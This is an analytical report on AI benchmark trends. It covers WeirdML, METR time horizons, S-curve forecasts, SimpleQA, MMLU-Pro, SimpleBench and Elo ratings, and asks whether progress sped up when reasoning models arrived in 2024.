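Results from the first version of WeirdML, which had six tasks and a longer time limit, show that moment in more detail. o1-preview scored 48.8% and GPT-4o scored 36.2%, a difference of 0.52 logits. That is less than half of R1's lead over V3 in programming contests, but more than R1's lead over V3 on everyday software work. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.16 logits higher than the ordinary version. A non-reasoning version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six weeks after o1-preview, scored higher than o1-preview, at 50.9%.

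That last result is due to one task. o1-preview did better than Sonnet on five of the six tasks, but scored 36% against Sonnet's 80% on recognising digits from 26 labelled examples. Programs failed more often on this task than on any other, and o1-preview had only five runs at it, compared with at least 15 for most models. Reasoning models probably had an advantage on WeirdML from the start, but it was too small to put them clearly ahead of the best ordinary model.

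### WeirdML results since April 2026

Scores have risen a good deal since then. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on 11 July, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 87.9%. A later issue has Fable 5 back in the lead at 91.9%, using a setting that allows more reasoning.

By mid-2025, at least one model had passed 55%, but none had passed 60%. The record rose by at least 32 points over the following year, compared with at most 30 points a year on average over the previous two years, even if it started from zero. This is weak evidence of a faster pace, which would have begun about a year after the first reasoning models, because raw percentages are not the corrected index and the latest record used a more expensive setting. If the data were fitted again, a single straight line might no longer be the best fit.

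More WeirdML results will not help answer the question for much longer, because the benchmark has little room left to show further progress. The average of the best scores achieved by any model on each task is 92.3%, according to WeirdML, and Fable 5 is within half a point of that.

### Subject mix in the four measures

The four measures overlap. The ECI already contained WeirdML and most of the tests in the mathematics index, and Epoch AI's current list of ECI benchmarks also includes METR's time horizons. The ECI and the mathematics index therefore agree partly because they count many of the same results. The time horizon is a better check on those two indices, but the tasks it adds are mainly software tasks.

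WeirdML also does little to slow the ECI's rise, because its shallow slope gives it little weight compared with a steeper test such as ARC-AGI when a model scores around 50% on both. The index can therefore include a test with a steadier trend without its shape changing much.

If the WeirdML result is real, the share of an index labelled "coding" barely helps predict the size of the jump. An index could swap one set of programming tests for another, keep the same stated mix of subjects, and lose much of its acceleration. The jump would depend on how closely each test resembles the tasks that developers train on. If the result comes from too little data, there is no contrast among the four measures, and they show only that progress in mathematics and software sped up.

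Neither reading shows what happened in knowledge, language or vision, because none of the four measures centres on them. The ECI includes tests of these subjects, but it can weight mathematics so heavily that its curve could have the same shape whether or not progress in them accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that the speed-up may be less general than its headline figures suggest and would like to add benchmarks from other subjects. It is difficult to find tests that are hard enough for the newest models but easy enough to have separated those of 2023.

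## Length of tasks in software and other fields

A time horizon expresses AI ability as the time a skilled person needs for a task. Every field has tasks that take people time, so horizons could show whether AI is more capable in mathematics than in software and whether it is improving faster there, which the ECI's subject versions can't show. METR developed the measure for software tasks, with results for models going back to 2019, and tried it in other fields in 2025.

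### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's figure for those. The AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

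METR (2026) then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p is the model's chance of success, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model passes 70% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 30% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. The logits of these rates are +0.85 and −0.85, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, which gives a time horizon of √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The logit falls by 1.69 while ln t rises by 2.77, so β = 0.61. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 6 minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon may therefore be reliable only on tasks that take people a few minutes. METR's actual fit uses all the tasks and gives less weight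 to each task from a large family of similar ones.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very short tasks can affect the horizon of a very strong model. METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

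### Doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1 with these doubling times. The last column converts the new ones into growth per year.

| Models included | Old suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

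The full series barely changed, partly because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old estimates. In the later periods, progress looks clearly faster on the new suite. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the gap between them grew from 26-fold to 61-fold.

METR attributes most changes of this kind to the tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The tasks were still mainly about software and research, so a new selection can alter the slope of a trend even when the mix of domains looks the same. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, does not account for every selection of tasks METR might reasonably have made.

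Long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. The update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) concedes that a systematic error in the estimated lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. If longer tasks take people less time than METR assumes, the estimated horizons of the newest models are too high, but those of the 2023 models are barely affected.

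### The March correction and the 16-hour limit

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

The January doubling times predate this fix, but it changes the trend less than it changes the results for individual models. The horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. A 20% cut removes a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the doubling time over that period by about 5%, from 89 days to perhaps 94.

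Other choices change the newest estimates more. After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Excluding the public tasks lowered this to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. METR also estimated that removing the noise in the task lengths would lower the 12-hour figure by roughly a third, though it could not rule out a reduction of 60% or no reduction.

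No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so the data provide little basis for fitting the curve of a model that passes most of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A flat or steep line above 16 hours would therefore be weak evidence about the pace of progress.

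### Time horizons in other fields

Kwa and Cheng's 2025 study for METR applied the method to existing benchmarks outside METR's suite. METR's preliminary results covered five fields besides software, and the full study later covered nine domains. In the table, "similar" means close to the software horizon, which was then about an hour and a half. The doubling times for mathematics and driving follow from the growth METR reported.

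| Field | Test or data | Preliminary horizon | Preliminary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | About 90 minutes | Doubling every 4–7 months |
| Mathematics contests | AIME | Similar | 50 times in a year, or doubling every 2 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | About 110 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No separate figure |
| Video questions | Video-MME | About 80 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No separate figure |
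| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Similar | 6 times in 3 years, or doubling every 14 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | OSWorld | About 100 times shorter | No separate figure |

These numbers are rough. METR warned of possible data problems at the time, and a unit conversion mistake initially made the video horizon 60 times too long. The broad pattern of levels holds in the later findings, where METR gives similar horizons for mathematics and software, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR also reports similar exponential trends across the domains it studied.

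The benchmarks had less careful human timings than METR's own tasks. For some, the researchers divided the average human time by the share of people who succeeded. If people spend 30 minutes on a question and 60% get it right, the adjusted length is 50 minutes. This adjustment brought the mathematics horizon closer to the others. METR ignores failed attempts when timing tasks in its own software suite, so the definition of human time differs somewhat between fields.

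Errors in the human times affect the horizons measured in a field much more than the doubling time. If every human time in a field is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon will be too, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error whose proportion varies with task length changes the doubling time. Timing errors are therefore a less likely explanation for the difference in doubling time between mathematics (two months) and driving (14 months) than they would be for a twofold difference in horizons. However, the driving figure covers three years and the mathematics figure only one.

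The gap between computer use and software is too large for timing errors to explain. In an essay on why AI had not automated even short jobs, Epoch AI notes that people solved about 73% of OSWorld's tasks with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems solved a little over 40%. METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception. A gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both fields improved at the same rate, computer use would stay about three to three and a half years behind software with a doubling every 196 days, or about a year and a half behind with one every 89 days.

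A deeper problem with the method is that when task length does not predict success, the slope β is close to zero and the horizon becomes almost arbitrary. This happened with video, where models' success hardly fell as the videos got longer. Running time is also a poor measure of the work, because people can often answer a question about an hour-long video in a few minutes by skipping through it. If a model answers 85% of questions about one-hour videos, the formula puts its horizon at 18 hours with β = 0.6 and at 324 hours with β = 0.3. The same problem can occur in software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours of work, and a model's chance of completing it.

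### Looking for a break outside software

Showing a break in 2024 in any field requires several models from before that year, several from after it, and tasks that distinguish all of them. None of the five preliminary comparisons clearly meets this standard.

Mathematics comes closest to showing a jump with reasoning models. Its time horizon rose 50-fold in one year, much faster than the long-run software trend, and reasoning models arrived during that year. But AIME was too hard for earlier models, so their horizons would depend on a few right answers, and there is no reliable earlier trend to compare with the rise.

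In science, the best models of 2025 were already close to the top of GPQA Diamond, so their scores had little room to rise. OSWorld only appeared in 2024. The driving data go back further, but a three-year average cannot show whether the pace changed during that period. A good driving series would still be a useful comparison, because Tesla's software does not answer questions by writing long chains of text. A speed-up there in late 2024 would point to some cause other than the new reasoning models.

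The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that most studies of reasoning techniques cover a narrow range of subjects, and it calls for wider testing in areas such as legal and scientific reasoning.

Researchers have since begun to extend this work to other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates METR-style horizons for a collection of mathematical programming problems. It compares METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially as the time a human needs increases. The two curves produce very similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the choice between them. The problems combine mathematics and programming, so they extend the evidence only slightly beyond the fields that reasoning training favours.

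*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts, finds a much later break. The trend in its main measure, the compute multiplier, changed in December 2025. The change also appears when the researchers plot the multiplier against the ECI instead of the date, so research judgement began improving faster relative to general ability as the ECI measures it. The researchers tried every release date with at least three models on each side and kept the best one, so the break could be a false alarm, as with the ECI.

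### When did the software trend change?

The faster software trend seems to begin before o1-preview. Refitting the trend to METR's record-setting models, leaving out a random fifth each time, gives a median breakpoint of April 2024. Half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May of that year, though one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The median matches the ECI's breakpoint, but Epoch AI's fit to METR's data put the breakpoint in October 2024, just after o1-preview, so the date depends on the models and the method.

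The strongest evidence against a sudden change in September 2024 comes from models without the new kind of reasoning training. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the record-setting models in METR's data. Anthropic released this model, which lacked that training, 40 days after o1-preview. Both it and the June version belong to the period of faster growth.

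One possible explanation is that developers used reinforcement learning on checkable programming tasks before they used it to produce long written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software for its time, which fits this explanation but does not establish how Anthropic trained it. If this explanation is right, the training method behind the acceleration was in use before o1-preview, the first publicly released reasoning model.

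The slow progress before 2024 matters just as much for the date. The table uses the models' release dates and METR's estimates on the new tasks.

| From | To | Horizon in minutes | Days between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 3.5 to 5 | 426 | 828 days |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 to 60 | 287 | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 60 to 214 | 164 | 89 days |

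The horizon hardly moved for 14 months after GPT-4, then grew at a fairly steady pace from May 2024 to August 2025. Any line with one bend will tend to bend near the end of that slow period, whatever made the later models better. But the interval for GPT-4o's horizon is 3 to 10 minutes. If the horizon were 10 minutes, the first doubling time would be 281 days and the second 111, a much milder change.

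Noise of this size also limits claims about individual months. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the second model was plainly more capable. METR notes that comparisons between models are more precise than the separate intervals imply, since all models are tested on the same tasks. But the comparisons are still too imprecise to distinguish a change in April from one in September.

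Nguyen and Fithian found another reason to interpret 2024 cautiously. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. On that curve, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold rise, to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain.

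Much of the growth in 2024 fell in this range, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress, though it is hard to say how much. METR's method fits a straight line through tasks of all lengths, which probably reduces the effect of the flat stretch. The flat stretch cannot explain why the horizon kept doubling every three months after it passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since their estimates do not use release dates.

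The early break therefore does not settle what role reasoning models played. More reinforcement learning during 2024 could have produced both the better ordinary models and the reasoning models that followed. A jump in September could also make the trend appear to bend in April, as in the refit of the ECI.

### One S-curve or two

Ge and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning training sustained a trend that was about to flatten. They first fit a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest before it starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

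They then separate progress into two parts:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R),

where h is the time horizon, B is the ability of the base model and R the quality of its reasoning. Both follow S-curves over time, and R counts as zero for models that do not use reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. In this version, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, while reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The claim that the inflection point has passed thus applies to the single curve and to base models, but not to the combined forecast at the time of publication.

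Multiplying the parts makes staggered improvements look like one exponential, because reasoning adds growth as base models slow down. To show this mathematically, the paper analyses a simpler product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The percentage growth rate of each curve only falls over time, so the growth rate of the product falls too. This simplified model can therefore explain why growth lasted, but not why the doubling time got shorter in 2024. The fitted model can explain the shorter doubling time because its second factor starts at 1 without reasoning and can rise quickly once reasoning models arrive.

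The S-curve fits past data with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison overstates its advantage because the errors are measured in minutes. A 10% error is 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about half a minute for GPT-4, so after squaring, the first counts roughly 1,000 times as much. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. METR fitted its own line to logarithms, which treat equal percentage errors alike. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present their model as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not as a firm forecast.

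Later results can test the single curve, because such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the value in early June should be around 100 minutes and the ceiling around 200. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks in December 2025. That alone did not refute the curve, since the interval began at 110 minutes.

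Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is much harder to fit to the single curve. The model was tested on the newer tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives only about five hours. Opus 4.6 fits the curve only if METR's most cautious adjustments are all applied at once. Restricting the test to private tasks, correcting for noisy task lengths and allowing for occasional failures on easy tasks together reduce its horizon to 5 hours and 9 minutes.

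Results for other models support the same conclusion. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, fitted an exponential trend to the time horizons of frontier models from before coding agents became common. All eight later models, up to April 2026, had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6. The study cautions that the choice of models and changes in the tasks may affect this result. The result is still strong evidence against a slowdown in 2025, which would have put the later models below the trend.

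The two-curve forecast is harder to test. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, so it probably also underestimated the models of early 2026. Its main prediction is a plateau after that, but by then the best models had reached the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. The ECI kept rising into the autumn, so a plateau in general ability by that point is unlikely, but this doesn't show what happened to horizons on software tasks.

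Progress could still come in separate waves even if the June 2026 date proves clearly wrong. Ge and colleagues expect growth to continue if another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives, and a third S-curve would postpone the plateau. Their equation cannot predict such a breakthrough, so its forecast depends on none arriving.

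## Knowledge, language and vision tests over time

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, and the ECI can weight mathematics heavily, so neither measure shows whether progress in other subjects continued at its old pace. If progress in knowledge, language and vision was smooth, scores in those subjects should have risen about as fast in the year after September 2024 as in the year before. Few tests have suitable scores from both before and after that date, and those tests give conflicting results.

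### Gains before and after September 2024

OpenAI's *simple-evals* has the most consistent figures. It is a public set of test programs with the company's results for its own models, from GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to o3 in April 2025. The models had no tools, but OpenAI let the ordinary ones reason step by step on most of the tests, which probably makes their gap to the reasoning models smaller than direct answers would.

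The table combines these results with dated scores from Epoch AI for two tests that OpenAI did not run. The three scores are the best at the start of the series, the best before o1-preview, and the best up to a year after it.

| Test | Subject | Scores (%) | Points before | Points after | Logits before | Logits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 84.7, 88.7, 93.3 | +4.0 | +4.6 | +0.35 | +0.57 |
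| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, harder | none, 73, 84 | no data | +11 | no data | +0.68 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 23.5, 40.1, 62.5 | +16.6 | +22.4 | +0.78 | +0.91 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in many languages | 87.1, 90.0, 93.7 | +2.9 | +3.7 | +0.29 | +0.50 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 83.2, 86.0, 90.2 | +2.8 | +4.2 | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| SimpleBench | Common-sense trick questions | 24, 28, 62 | +4 | +34 | +0.21 | +1.43 |
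| VPCT | Physics in pictures | none, 34, 66 | no data | +32 | no data | +1.33 |
| GPQA (for comparison) | Graduate-level science | 42.5, 53.1, 83.4 | +10.6 | +30.3 | +0.43 | +1.49 |
| MATH (for comparison) | Competition mathematics | 64.3, 76.6, 98.2 | +12.3 | +21.6 | +0.60 | +2.81 |

The periods are only roughly a year long. For MMLU, MGSM, DROP, GPQA and MATH, the first runs from November 2023 to August 2024 and the second from August 2024 to April 2025, and both cover only OpenAI's models. SimpleQA and SimpleBench start in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus. The MMLU-Pro row runs from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1 and uses DeepSeek's comparison. OpenAI switched to a 500-question version of MATH when it tested o1.

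MMLU scores rose by similar amounts in percentage points, 4.0 before o1-preview and 4.6 after. In logits, the second gain is 1.6 times the first. The same ratio is 1.7 for MGSM and 1.9 for DROP, compared with 3.5 for GPQA and 4.7 for MATH. MMLU's ceiling therefore at least partly explains why its percentage-point gains are so similar, though its speed-up was still much smaller than that in mathematics. The exact size of the MMLU speed-up is uncertain, because the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 1.6 if 5% of the test's answer keys were wrong.

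Guessing has the opposite effect on GPQA. Epoch AI ran this test itself, and its results cover two full years. The best score rose from 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then to 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. The gain in logits was 0.78 in the first year and 1.74 in the second, or 2.2 times as much. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing gets a quarter of them right. After correcting for guessing, the gains are 1.41 and 2.02, and the second is only 1.4 times the first.

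Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reports 73.3% on GPQA for o1-preview, but the model scored 50% in Epoch AI's run, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A chart that switched from one tester to the other in September 2024 could show a large jump or none.

### Recall of obscure facts

SimpleQA is a purer test of knowledge than MMLU or GPQA, because reasoning can do little to help a model produce a fact it never learned. Its 4,326 questions include who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and two people had to arrive independently at the same answer to each one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. Throughout 2024 and 2025, the best scores stayed far below the ceiling set by that error rate.

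The record rose mostly in two jumps, both from models without reasoning training. It was 23.5% for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 24.2% for GPT-4 Turbo in April, then jumped to 39.0% with GPT-4o in May. OpenAI's August version of GPT-4o reached 40.1%. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, raised the record by only 2.3 points, and the full o1 added 0.2. GPT-4.5 then scored 62.5% in February 2025. In logits, the May 2024 jump was about seven times as large as the gain from o1-preview.

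Reasoning for longer did not help o3 with these questions. According to OpenAI, o3 scored 49.4% at both the low and default reasoning levels and 48.6% at the high level. On GPQA, moving from low to high raised its score from 78.6% to 83.4%. Model size seems to matter far more for recall than longer reasoning does. Wei and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, and in their tests o1-preview scored 42.7% and o1-mini 8.1%. DeepSeek's training stages suggest that reinforcement learning can help a model retrieve facts it has already learned, but this effect was too small to stand out in OpenAI's record scores.

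The jump in May 2024 has two possible causes besides better knowledge. First, the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got wrong. This lowered those models' scores and could make their successors look better by comparison. The second possible cause is more guessing. GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%. Sonnet's overall score was nine points lower, but it got 44.5% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o.

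The 9.2% of questions that o1-preview left unanswered cannot hide a big jump in its score. If it had guessed on all of them and been right a fifth of the time, its score would have risen by less than two points. It was more selective than GPT-4o, though, and answered 48.1% of the questions wrongly, compared with GPT-4o's 60.8%. A measure that penalised wrong answers would therefore show more progress in September 2024 than a count of right ones.

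SimpleQA is a clear counterexample to a general speed-up, because recall improved more slowly after reasoning models arrived. The record score rose by 0.78 logits in the five months to August 2024 and by 0.91 in the following year. The early rate rests on few models and may be inflated by how the questions were chosen, but nothing in the series suggests that progress sped up after August 2024.

### Changes to the test

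Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later removed duplicates and disputed answers from the test and balanced its topics, leaving 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original included 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Without tools, GPT-4o scored 34.4% on the new version, o3 51.6%, GPT-5 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.3%.

The cleaning also made newer models look better relative to GPT-4o. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. On the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and caution, o3 led GPT-4o by 11.6 points on the original questions and by 17.0 on the new ones. Changing the questions alone increased the apparent progress by almost half.

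Changing the instructions can have an even greater effect. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. On 27 August 2026 Epoch AI therefore added an instruction to guess and retired all scores measured without it. The retested models' average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

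Joining scores from different versions of SimpleQA into one series could mislead, as Anthropic's models show. Claude 3 Opus scored 23.5% on the original version. Claude Opus 4 scored 19.2% on the new version in 2025, when it attempted only 35.5% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 46% under the instruction to guess. Much of the drop between the first two scores came from Opus 4 attempting fewer questions, since it was right on 54.1% of those it attempted, against 38.8% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of the later rise came from the new instruction.

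### GPT-5.2, recall and search

GPT-5.2 probably did worse on SimpleQA Verified than earlier GPT-5 models, as reported, although the available scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives the model 37%, compared with the 50.9% that Haas and colleagues measured for GPT-5. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of 14 points. The new instruction to guess should have helped GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 had answered almost 95% of the questions without it. But the two groups may have used different reasoning levels and graders, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists no score on the test that would allow a comparison under the same conditions.

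Over the same step, the ECI rose from 150 to 155, and the score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from 22% to 32%. If the drop in recall is real, an index can rise while scores in one of its subjects fall. SimpleQA Verified now contributes to the ECI, so a weak result there would lower GPT-5.2's estimate somewhat, but not enough to cancel its gains elsewhere.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 makes fewer mistakes is compatible with a decline in recall, because a model that remembers less can make up for it by searching well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 30% fewer responses with errors than for GPT-5.1 on real queries from ChatGPT users. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the share of responses with errors as 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. Both models had access to search in this comparison, and other AI models checked the answers.

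Giving models search can raise scores enough to create an acceleration by itself. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools correctly answered nearly all of the questions in their test. If a chart used scores without tools up to 2024 and scores with search afterwards, it could rise from about 50% to almost 100% without any change in what the models had learned.

### General knowledge

MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover more familiar subjects than SimpleQA, and scores on both did jump when reasoning models arrived. On MMLU, o1-preview scored 90.8%, five weeks after GPT-4o had scored 88.7%. This gain of 0.23 logits was about two-thirds of what OpenAI's models had gained in the previous nine months. GPT-4.5 matched o1-preview's score five months later without reasoning training, so OpenAI's models might soon have made part of this gain without it.

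The step is clearer on MMLU-Pro, where R1 led V3 by about half a logit and came out less than four weeks after it. Developers took about ten months to gain the next half-logit, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 89.8% in Artificial Analysis's tests in November 2025. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis ran the test separately, and even a single model can get quite different scores from different sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 75.1% in the developer-reported results listed by the directory There's An AI For That, but about 78% in DeepSeek's comparison.

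Some of the jump on MMLU-Pro reflects mathematics rather than knowledge. According to question counts published by Chen, one of the test's creators, mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering supply 39% of the 12,032 questions and 62% of the questions that the creators added to those taken from MMLU. LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro* repeats the creators' finding that step-by-step reasoning raised scores on MMLU-Pro, in contrast to the original MMLU. An index that replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro would become more sensitive to reasoning training while keeping its "knowledge" label.

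MMLU-Pro scores have been flat since late 2025 because the test has become too easy to show whether progress continued. In Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, the three best results lie between 89.5% and 89.8%, a gap about the size of the random error expected with 12,000 questions. LLM Stats lists 89.6% for Qwen3.7 Max, a later model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro* marks the test as saturated. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its index.

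Overall, knowledge scores did not rise smoothly. General-knowledge scores rose in a modest step with the first reasoning models, and recall of obscure facts rose in larger steps at other times. Raw MMLU percentages fit the claim of smooth progress fairly well, but they are the least informative of the three series.

### Reading, common sense and other languages

OpenAI describes MGSM and DROP as saturated for its newer models, and scores on both tests are erratic. On MGSM, o1-preview scored 90.8%, 0.8 points more than GPT-4o in August. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 then scored 86.9% each, below GPT-4 Turbo's result from November 2023. A three-point fall between successive models is about as large as the whole gain in either period, so MGSM cannot show whether the pace changed.

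On the reading test DROP, o1-preview scored 74.8%, more than 11 points below the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. Three months later, the full o1 set the record at 90.2%. o3 scored 82.3% at the low reasoning level, 80.6% at the default and 89.8% at the high level. The scores probably depend on how closely a model's answer matches the expected wording as well as on whether it understood the passage, so DROP's apparent speed-up, from 0.22 to 0.40 logits, deserves little weight.

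MGSM is also a poor measure of language ability, since it consists of translated school arithmetic problems. A multilingual version of MMLU would be a better test. Qwen3 gained somewhat less from reasoning on such a test than on the English one. If that result holds for other models, multilingual knowledge scores also made a modest jump in late 2024. But without a series of scores from 2023 onwards, there is too little data to tell whether the trend changed.

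SimpleBench contains problems that are easy for most people but hard for models, because the wording invites a careless answer. It showed the clearest jump of any language test. The record rose from 24% for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 28% for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. In September o1-preview scored 42%, a gain of 0.62 logits and three times the gain from February to June. The full o1 reached only 40% in its best run. The record then rose in smaller steps to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025.

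This jump weakens the claim that language progress was smooth, but it was not confined to reasoning models. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% on SimpleBench, 13 points more than the June version and one point less than o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 31%, and o3-mini scored 23%, below the older Claude 3 Opus. Scores rose quickly in the autumn of 2024 among models trained in different ways, but some reasoning models still scored poorly.

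The size of the lasting acceleration on SimpleBench also depends on how one counts the summer of 2024, because no model set a record between 20 June and 12 September. The later pace was about twice the earlier pace if the first period ends with the June record, and about five times the earlier pace if it continues until o1-preview came out. Neither figure is reliable, since there were only a handful of records before September, but both show faster progress in the later period.

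### Writing and human preferences

Writing has no answer key, so the usual measure is a vote. On LMArena, a website for comparing models, users see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and choose the better one. The votes become ratings similar to those of chess players. Artificial Analysis uses ratings of this kind for some of its tests, including one in which models build interactive 3D scenes. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

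P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. Only differences count, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

A rating of 1,300 therefore describes how a model does against the other models on the list, not what share of its answers are good. If every model improved by the same amount, the votes would split as before and the ratings would not have to change. The ratings can show progress over time only if users keep voting on older models alongside new ones. Ratings also have no fixed maximum, so they don't flatten at 100% as accuracy scores do, although votes carry less information once users can no longer tell which answer is better.

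The mix of prompts affects ratings much as the mix of tests affects an index. Suppose a new model solves every hard mathematics prompt and an old one solves none, and users choose between them at random on all other prompts because the answers are equally good. If 10% of the prompts are hard mathematics, the new model wins 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 points. If 30% are, the same model wins 65% and leads by 108 points. If better models led users to ask harder questions, the ratings would accelerate partly because the prompts had changed.

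A more attractive style can have the same effect. If two models are equally accurate but users prefer one model's layout 65% of the time, that model also leads by 108 points, so the lead alone can't distinguish better formatting from a leap in mathematics.

A rating difference of 100 points equals 0.58 logits, but converted ratings are still not comparable with the gains in the table, because they measure the odds of winning a vote, while a gain on MMLU measures a change in the odds of a right answer.

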